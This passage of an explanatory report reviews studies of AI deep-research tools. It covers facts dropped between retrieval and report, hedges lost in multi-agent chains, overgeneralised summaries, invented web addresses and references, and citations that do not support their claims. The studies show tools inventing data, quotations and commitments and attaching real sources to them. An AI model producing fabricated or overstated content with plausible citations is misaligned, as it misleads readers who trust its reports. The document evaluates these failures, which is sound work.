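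A tool can also leave out material it has already retrieved. *DRBench Pro* compared the facts in each model's retrieved material with those in its final report on 24 tasks. Overall, 47.0% of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material were no longer fully covered in the report. Qwen3.8 Max kept the most, 65.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus the least, 36.4%. Facts further from the main topic were more likely to be left out. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the facts one link from the starting article and 46% of those three links away.

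Some omission is ordinary editing, since a report that included everything would be unreadable. A strict length limit makes the choice harder. When the researchers asked for 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank to about half their usual length and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. But the reader can't see what the tool discarded or why. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), a small comparison of Google's and OpenAI's tools on academic surveys, found that Google's condensed its material heavily and often didn't mention many of the sources it had collected.

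### When evidence is missing at the writing stage

A missing source may not leave a visible gap in the report, because the model may fill it with something else. Yu and colleagues tested two open report-writing systems on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark of long reports. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research ran on a model called Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 again judged both systems, including the one that ran on it, and could assign more than one failure to a report.

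| Judge's verdict | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Invented content | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the instructions | 51 | 7 |
| Neglected contradictions or relied too much on some sources | 10 | 23 |

In 60 of the 80 cases where Step Deep Research invented content, the judge found no other failure. Yu and colleagues think the system was trying to fill every part of the required structure and made up data where it lacked evidence. If so, a tool that missed a source early on could fill the gap with an invented figure in the finished report, making the omission even harder to notice. The two systems differ in both software and model, so we can't tell from the test which difference explains the contrast.

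The judge found invented content more than three times as often in Step Deep Research's reports as in Open Deep Research's. DeepResearch Bench's own measure of report quality barely reflected this difference, with scores of 0.48 for Step Deep Research and 0.54 for Open Deep Research.

### Which sources get in

AI tools tend to favour widely cited sources. In the cardiology comparison, the typical article ChatGPT-5 returned had 130 citations, compared with 31 for PubMed. ChatGPT-5's articles also came from journals with a higher impact factor, a measure based on how often other papers cite a journal. Well-cited papers are often good, so this preference may help a reader who wants an introduction. But it makes recent or dissenting work less likely to appear, and can leave out one side of a dispute. Ong and colleagues saw a tendency towards mainstream ideas when they tested four tools on research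 linking the eye to general health. Supplying a list of essential papers reduced this tendency somewhat.

Benchmarks can have the same bias. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) uses citation data to measure how important a report's sources are. Its retrieval measures count only links to arXiv, where researchers post papers, so a report gets no credit on those measures for a relevant book or government document.

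The evidence of a bias against older sources is weaker. In cardiology, ChatGPT-5's articles were typically 3.2 years from the reference date, almost the same as PubMed's 3.4. But old papers can be difficult to use even when a tool has them. Romanov and colleagues gave models the calcium papers directly. Some from the 1980s used terms that have since changed. Two were available only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text corrupted the exponents in some numbers.

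The language of a task has had little measured effect on scores so far. Li and colleagues found average scores of 38.4% for tasks written in English and 40.3% for tasks written in Chinese. Only Grok showed a statistically significant difference, scoring 36.8% in English and 41.6% in Chinese. But these scores don't show which languages the sources were in, since a tool could answer a Chinese question mostly from English pages. Ong and colleagues worry that tools will favour English-language work from Western countries because it dominates the internet, but they did not measure this.

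Tools also tend to use second-hand accounts. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* found that Google's and OpenAI's tools relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original research, and that both included links to social media sites such as Facebook and Reddit. Ong and colleagues likewise found passages that paraphrased existing reviews. A review is easier to find and condense than the studies it covers, but its mistakes and omissions will carry over into the report.

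Much of the material on popular subjects is poor because they attract content farms, websites that publish large numbers of cheap articles to draw search traffic. Thompson thinks this is why deep research often does worst on the most popular topics and better on precise, obscure ones, where the only pages are papers and articles by people who know the subject. This is one user's impression from early 2025, and his friend's industry is a clear exception, since the information that mattered was hardly on the web at all.

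Other pages are meant to mislead. A heat pump installer could publish a ranking of Sacramento installers under a neutral-sounding name and put itself first, hoping that AI tools will repeat the result. AI tools can also miss that a paper has been retracted, meaning that the journal has withdrawn it because of serious errors or misconduct. A copy on another website may carry no retraction notice, so a tool that reads only that copy can cite the paper as if it were still valid. In both cases the cited page supports the claim even if the claim is false, so finding the problem takes a separate search for the ranking site's owner or the paper's current status on the journal's page.

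## How claims change between the source and the report

A deep-research tool can find the right source and still misreport it. In many systems, one model reads the pages and another writes the report. A searcher runs queries and condenses the pages they return, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assigns the research tasks and writes the report from the notes. Each step works only from the text that earlier steps passed on. If the searcher leaves out how many homes a survey covered, the researcher can't restore the number, and nothing in the notes shows that it is missing.

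The example below is constructed. It follows one finding about heat pumps from a web page to a report.

| Stage | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | In a survey of 140 Sacramento homes that had replaced electric baseboard heaters, heat pumps may have reduced winter bills by about 30%. | |
| Searcher | A survey suggests that heat pumps may have reduced winter bills by about 30%. | The sample is gone |
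| Researcher | Heat pumps reduced winter bills by about 30%. | The hedge is gone |
| Orchestrator | Heat pumps cut winter bills by 30%, so switching will save homeowners money. | A general conclusion appears |

Each sentence is a fairly close paraphrase of the one above it, and the figure never changes. The report can also keep its link to the original page, where a reader can find the figure by searching for "30%". But the survey covered only homes with electric baseboard heaters, which are expensive to run. A homeowner with a gas furnace might save much less, or nothing, and would have no reason to suspect this from reading the report.

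### Testing each step

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps at which errors enter the three open-source systems ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator, the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher and Tavily, a commercial search service, as its searcher. MS-Agent used GPT-5 as its orchestrator and smaller versions of GPT-5 for the other roles. TrajectoryKit used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for every role.

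The test compares a sentence with the material that the step received, whether or not that material was correct. A researcher that repeats something a searcher made up therefore passes, and the error counts against the searcher. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, first copies the passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the judge labels the sentence a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge sets aside any passages without citations and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. It then looks at the sentence's citations. If there are any, it keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence and checks the support again. The first check that fails determines the error type.

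| Error type | Definition | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | A researcher's note gives invented commands for Google's cloud software |
| Uncited input reliance | The support depends on a passage that has no citation | A sentence about financial models draws on an uncited research note |
| Uncited output | Cited passages support the sentence, but it has no citation | The report repeats a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing it |
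| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations but lacks one that it needs | A press release supports PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but not the accompanying claim that this is 0.5% of its annual fee income |

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per role from each. The table shows the share of these sentences with an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
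|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from single pages | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of single pages | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Research plan | 22.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that combined several pages made many more errors than steps that handled one page at a time. Part of the gap in error rates between AI-Q's extracts and its notes comes from how they were tested. An extract is copied from a known page, so it can't lose its citation, and the judge checks only whether taking it out of context has changed its meaning. But MS-Agent's single-page summaries were newly written, and only 0.9% of them had errors, so combining sources does seem to be harder than condensing one.

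The choice of model probably matters too. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in the AI-Q researcher's notes, and more than half of the sampled sentences in those notes contained something that the inputs didn't fully support. The orchestrator ran on a much stronger model, and hallucinations made up 31% of its errors. TrajectoryKit didn't use a stronger model at the end, and most of the errors in every role were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues didn't run the same system with different models, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

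Graduate students checked the judge on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdict matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. It also agreed with the students on the supporting passages in 75% of the relevant cases. Because the judge differed from the human label on roughly one sentence in four, small differences in the table mean little, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 3.8% against 70.8%.

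### Where the final errors began

Many errors in the notes never reach a reader, because the orchestrator uses only some of what it receives. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also traced the errors in the finished reports. They took each sentence that needed a citation but had none that supported it, and worked backwards from the orchestrator. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, and these citations counted as missing because readers can't open them.

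In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher's notes had more than twice the orchestrator's error rate. This is largely because the trace starts with the orchestrator's sentence and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the trace records an uncited output at the orchestrator and never examines the researcher's note. The test also treats any use of uncited material as the orchestrator's fault, even if the researcher left out the citation. The researcher therefore contributed to at least 14.8% of the errors.

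About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the other 30% were hallucinations. Uncited output alone made up 48% of the errors. An uncited sentence may be accurate, but the reader can't easily check it. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often cited a real source for an invented statistic.

One of the AI-Q traces concerns the US Space Force's new office for cislunar activity (activity between the Earth and the Moon). The search service's answer included a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases and share it with civilian users, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the commitment and attached its links, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately. The finished report cited three real articles for the invented commitment.

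In another trace, the orchestrator made the researcher's error harder to spot. The researcher had invented a procedure, complete with commands, for scheduling capacity in Google's cloud software, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits. Anyone who tried the invented commands would have discovered the error at once, but the orchestrator's version left them out.

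*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this effect with 346 planted errors in a chain of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. GPT-4o, as judge, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Adding a retrieval-based check raised these rates to 97.7% and 76.3%. The reviewer did little to help, since 82 of the planted errors escaped both checks in its output. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also found that early errors carried forward in the six deep-research tools it audited, though its tasks were chosen to expose such failures.

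### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on their results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q separately. AI-Q's researcher normally sends the orchestrator a written note that ends with extracts from the cited pages. The first change removed the note and kept the extracts. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Both tests used 50 English tasks, which is why the starting recall differs from the 58.7% above.

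| Version | Citation recall | Citation accuracy | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts without notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points without a noticeable loss of quality. The standard errors on the recall figures are between 3 and 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. Even after the changes, about 30% of the sentences that needed support from a citation didn't have it.

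In a repeat of the trace after the instruction was added, uncited output fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, but other citation faults rose from about 22% to 47%. Some sentences that would have had no citation may have had an incomplete one instead. The researcher's share of the final errors grew from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected if fewer traces were stopping at the orchestrator.

### Relaying and condensing

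Models can restate a text several times and keep most of its facts, but they can also carry its errors forward. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and had them pass each brief along six times, with instructions to restate all of it. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a very small one kept between 61.2% and 81.7%. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chain, the wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

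Deep-research systems select and shorten text rather than copy it, and qualifications tend to disappear in the process. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructed to share the important parts. By the end, about 50 words and 34% of the 26 tracked details remained. The city's name survived in every run. The half-life was one step for hedges and one to three steps for percentages and quotations. No research tool has a chain of 100 steps, but these losses came early enough to matter in a chain of three.

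In the same experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them for assertiveness from 0 to 10. When relayed, all ten moved towards a score of about 4.4, so the tentative versions became more assertive and the most assertive ones less so. A report can therefore make a cautious study and a reckless press release sound about equally reliable. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

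### Overgeneralised findings

Research findings often come with many qualifications that a summary can lose. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in journal articles and, in most fields, found them in nearly all the articles. The largest study of AI summaries of such findings is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals.

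They looked for three ways of broadening a result. A summary may turn a statement about the people in a study into one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It may change the past tense to the present, which presents a result from one sample as generally true. Or it may turn a description into a recommendation. The orchestrator's sentence in the heat pump example does all three. In a real case, a trial had found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for this group, and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

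The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broad conclusions. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves contained one. The request for accuracy was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
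| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

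The newer models, tested in March 2025, mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But the share of broad conclusions rose from 19% with Claude 2 to 40% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about the same share as with ChatGPT-4.5.

They also compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with NEJM Journal Watch summaries of the same articles, which medical experts write for other doctors. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. This is a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models. The study also counts a change of tense as a broader claim even if the evidence justifies it. A rate of 65% therefore means that 65% of the summaries contained a kind of conclusion that was much rarer in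 the originals, not that they were false.

### Later tests

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models on a narrower question, whether a rewritten sentence sounds as certain as the original. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. A model judge compared the two texts directly and picked the more certain one, rather than scoring each separately. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the judge was closer to their average opinion than a typical individual was. The table shows results for the largest model tested from each company on rewriting scientific findings as newspaper copy.

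| Model | More certain | Less certain | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of findings less often than the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so in 74.8% of cases. GPT-5.4 changed it slightly more often than the smallest model in its family, but it usually made the claim weaker. Newspaper style accounts for some of the changes, but five mostly smaller models still changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64.0% of cases when they only had to paraphrase the findings.

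The task closest to a deep-research report was summarizing academic abstracts for a literature review. On this task, the same five models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims, and made them more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain. Belem and colleagues haven't checked this part of their method against human judgments as thoroughly as the rest. They also had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output. For sentences from X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty in 20% of cases after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

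In these tests, asking for care helped somewhat. Combining instructions to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original's certainty reduced the share of rewrites that changed the claim from 64.3% to 41.9% in the newspaper task and from 50.6% to 40.1% in plain paraphrasing. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the tendency towards overconfidence, so a user is probably better off asking a tool to keep each study's hedges than to be accurate. Reducing the randomness of a model's output, which Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, increased the distortion here.

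Strong models can also avoid distortion on some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave models questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers, though they often left things out. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors, some of which affected its assessment of how strong a paper's evidence was. Each question concerned a single paper, so the result fits the low error rates for single pages in AI-Q and MS-Agent.

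### How short a summary can be

Some loss of detail is the purpose of a summary. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, describe the trade-off with a formula for the value of a summary of length L:

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

In the formula, R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, C is the effort of reading, and U is how far the reader can safely act on the text. Shortening a long summary at first increases its value, because C falls faster than R. But below a certain length, the text no longer includes the conditions under which the finding holds, so U falls sharply, and so does the summary's value. They use the formula to state their argument and haven't fitted it to data.

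The critical length depends on the reader's purpose. Somebody deciding whether to open a paper may need only the direction of its result, while a doctor writing a treatment guideline needs to know which patients it applies to. Spitale and Germani worry most about summaries written for the first purpose and later used for the second. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked an AI summary being reused this way, and that many readers would read nothing if they didn't have an imperfect summary. They recommend links that lead directly to the supporting passage. Such a link would let the homeowner in the example find the passage about the 140 homes and their baseboard heaters in a few seconds, whereas a link to a forty-page document would leave them to search for it.

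## Whether the citations exist and support the claims

A citation is useful only if the link opens, the page is on topic, and the page supports the sentence that cites it. A click and a glance are usually enough to check the first two, but checking for support can mean reading a long document.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, includes examples of a citation to an irrelevant page and a citation to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, including "fentanyl-related items", and cited a White House page about the tariffs. But according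 to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. A reader would have to read the page carefully to catch this error, while opening ChatGPT's link would be enough to see that the citation was wrong.

### Citation recall and citation accuracy

Researchers use two main measures of support. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations support them, counting only claims that need a citation. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence citing it. The table shows both for an imagined five-sentence report in which every sentence needs a citation.

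| Sentence | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The utility offers a rebate of up to $3,000. | The utility's rebate page | Yes |
| 2. Only approved installers qualify. | The rebate page and the utility's guide for installers | Yes, from both |
| 3. Installation takes about two days. | None | No |
| 4. A heat pump cuts winter bills by 30%. | A page about tax credits | No |
| 5. The equipment lasts about 15 years. | The manufacturer's manual | Yes |

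Citations support three of the report's five sentences, so citation recall is 60%. Four of its five citations support their sentences, so citation accuracy is 80%. If the report kept only the citation in the first sentence, its accuracy would rise to 100% and its recall would fall to 20%. A report can therefore have high citation accuracy even when most of its sentences have no citation.

Leaving dead links out of the calculation can inflate the accuracy figure. Suppose the page about tax credits never existed. A tester who skips links that don't open would count only the other four citations, all of them good, and report 100% accuracy. The tester therefore needs to check separately whether each page exists.

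### Whether the address ever existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report the largest such test in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They extracted about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems' answers to the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench and used a program to request each page. They counted an address as dead if the site returned an error or didn't respond, except when the error code was 403, which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors.

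A dead address may have worked once, so Rao and colleagues looked up each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had existed and later gone offline. If it had none, they counted the address as invented:

invented addresses = dead addresses − dead addresses with an archived copy

| System | Addresses | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
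| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
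| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep-research tools together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But the combined rate mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied 73% of the two tools' addresses. OpenAI's tool invented 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search.

A long research process doesn't always lead to more invented addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented addresses almost three times as often in deep-research mode as with ordinary search, but OpenAI's deep-research tool invented them less often than all four of the company's other models. The number of invented addresses in each report also depends on how many links the tool includes. Gemini gave 113 addresses per question, about 15 of them invented, while OpenAI's tool gave 41, of which one or two were invented.

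Rao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many pages may blend their addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's deep-research tool may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened, but they couldn't inspect either product to check. About 65% of the dead addresses from OpenAI's tool had an archived copy, so the tool had probably found real pages that were gone by the time of the test. None of the dead addresses from the company's other four models had an archived copy. This would make sense if those models sometimes wrote addresses from memory, although each had only 18 to 35 dead addresses.

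### Differences between fields

Rao and colleagues also gave three newer models questions that experts had written in 32 fields. This test covered 168,021 web addresses. The table shows the share of dead addresses in some of the fields.

| Field | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
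| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| History | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Economics | 6.2% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the field. In medicine, Claude's rate was more than three times Gemini's. Rao and colleagues think medical links may stop working more often because health organisations move or remove pages as their guidelines change.

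These figures include every dead address, even those of pages that once existed, so they don't show that models invent more sources in theology than in business. The addresses also came from the data each company's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers, so readers may never have seen some of them. The table is therefore better evidence of how quickly pages disappear in each field, and of how up to date the search tools are, than of fabrication.

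### Limits of the archive test

The archive test can misclassify both real and invented pages. The Wayback Machine doesn't have a copy of every page, so a real page that went offline before the archive copied it counts as invented. This probably happens most with small, little-visited sites. Some sites also respond to any address with a normal page instead of an error, so an invented address on such a site would count as live.

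Leaving out the blocked pages seems to have introduced little error. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of uncertain addresses in a real browser, and only 0.3% of those with the 403 code were dead. They describe their figures as lower bounds on invention. But real pages missing from the archive push the figures up, and the researchers didn't measure how many are missing, so the 13.3% for Gemini is better read as an estimate than as a lower bound.

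The answers came from models current in 2025, and later tests of links have had better results. A tool can also check its links before delivering a report. In another experiment by Rao and colleagues, this removed nearly all the dead links.

### References in medicine

Academic references often list only authors, a title and a journal, with no link to test. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in a medical internet journal, brings together several small tests of such references. In 2025, Keplinger and colleagues had five deep-research tools write a review of the dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool led to an identifiable paper, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Between 47% and 50% of the references from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity had invented authors or titles.

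OpenAI's tool did well at citing papers that exist, but more than half of the cited statements in its review contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresented the source. The tool misread results, took findings out of context and added details that the papers didn't contain. A reader who checked only that the papers were real would have missed these errors.

In an example that went well, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's tool for recent biomarkers that predict whether a patient will respond to cancer immunotherapy, and it produced a table with references in under eight minutes. They checked the whole table against the original papers and found it accurate. One example isn't enough to tell how often the tool succeeds, but it shows that errors aren't inevitable, even on a technical subject. Wong and colleagues believe that the latest models have mostly stopped making up references,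 and that the remaining problems are small bibliographic errors and real references attached to claims they don't support. This matches Illingworth's experience.

Free chatbots may still do much worse. In March 2026, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, asked four of them for ten articles on each of three medical topics, and repeated each request three times. Of the 360 references requested, only 128 matched a real article exactly. The chatbots didn't make up all the others:

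| Outcome | References |
|---|---|
| Matched a real article exactly | 128 |
| Had a wrong detail or didn't exist | 62 |
| Wasn't a journal article | 83 |
| The chatbot never supplied it | 87 |

Grok supplied 71 of the exact matches, ChatGPT 46, Perplexity 11 and Meta AI none. De Caro and colleagues used the chatbots without logging in, so they got older models such as GPT-4o, and they did not use deep-research modes. The results are a reason for caution about free products, but they do not measure what the best systems can do.

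How a tool obtains its references probably has a large effect on whether they are real. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, draws on curated databases. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but judged that DeepSeek had fabricated 33% of its references and ChatGPT-4o 15%. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found that OpenEvidence was the only AI tool with no invented references, which suggests that it may take them from existing search systems instead of generating them. A tool that copies a reference from a database record has little opportunity to invent one, but it can still attach the reference to the wrong claim.

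### Whether the page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests to the same reports. They built a research agent at the consulting firm PwC and ran it with 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program matched the sentences in each report to their citations and tried to open the links. A model judge then decided separately whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

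| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
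| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links worked much more often than those in the answers Rao and colleagues tested. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, even though this test counted blocked and paywalled pages as failures, so invented addresses must have been very rare for that model, at least with PwC's agent.

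Pass rates for whether the citations supported the claims were far lower, from 39% to 77%. Some newer models did worse than older ones, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scoring 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models tested passed 24% to 51% of the time, and each produced a properly cited report for fewer than half of the questions.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. Onweller and colleagues report 130 questions, but the models' completion rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model rather than 130. They adjusted the fact-check judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

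### What a failed fact check means

A claim that fails this fact check can still be true, because the judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it or lacked the relevant facts, or if the judge was uncertain. Some of these failures may also come from the way the test works.

One possible cause is how much of each page the judge received. When judging the topic, it received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention such a limit for the fact check, but they describe using the same page content in both tests. If the limit applied to both, the judge would have failed any true claim whose evidence came later in the page. The opening of a page is usually enough to identify its topic but doesn't contain all its facts, so the limit would lead to high scores for topic and low scores for support, as in the table. The paper doesn't include enough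 detail to determine whether the limit applied to the fact check.

Another cause is that the program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. In the five-sentence heat pump report, it could test the sentence about installation time against the page about tax credits. This sixth pair of sentence and citation would fail, lowering the score from 80% to 67%. The rule is reasonable because people often put one citation at the end of several related sentences, but it makes a missing citation harder to distinguish from a bad one.

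The judge also considers each citation separately. If a sentence takes a heat pump's price from one page and its lifetime from another, and cites both, the two pages together fully support it. But each citation could fail because neither page contains both facts.

Other tests have produced higher figures. Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation accuracy of 87.6% for AI-Q. DeepResearch Bench's own results, cited by Rao and colleagues, range from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research tool to 94% for Claude with search. On FINDER, a benchmark of 100 complex tasks, OpenAI's o3-based tool got 66% of its citations right, the best result of the 13 systems tested, according to The Decoder. The figures for OpenAI's tool differ by 12 points between these two benchmarks, so no single number describes how often a citation supports its claim. In the tests, citations failed to support their claims more often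 than their links failed. Even at 94%, a report with 100 citations would have six that don't support their sentences.

The newest models that Onweller and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so we can't tell from these results whether newer models' citations support their claims better.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether citations get better when a model searches more. They set limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated the fact check at each limit.

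| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

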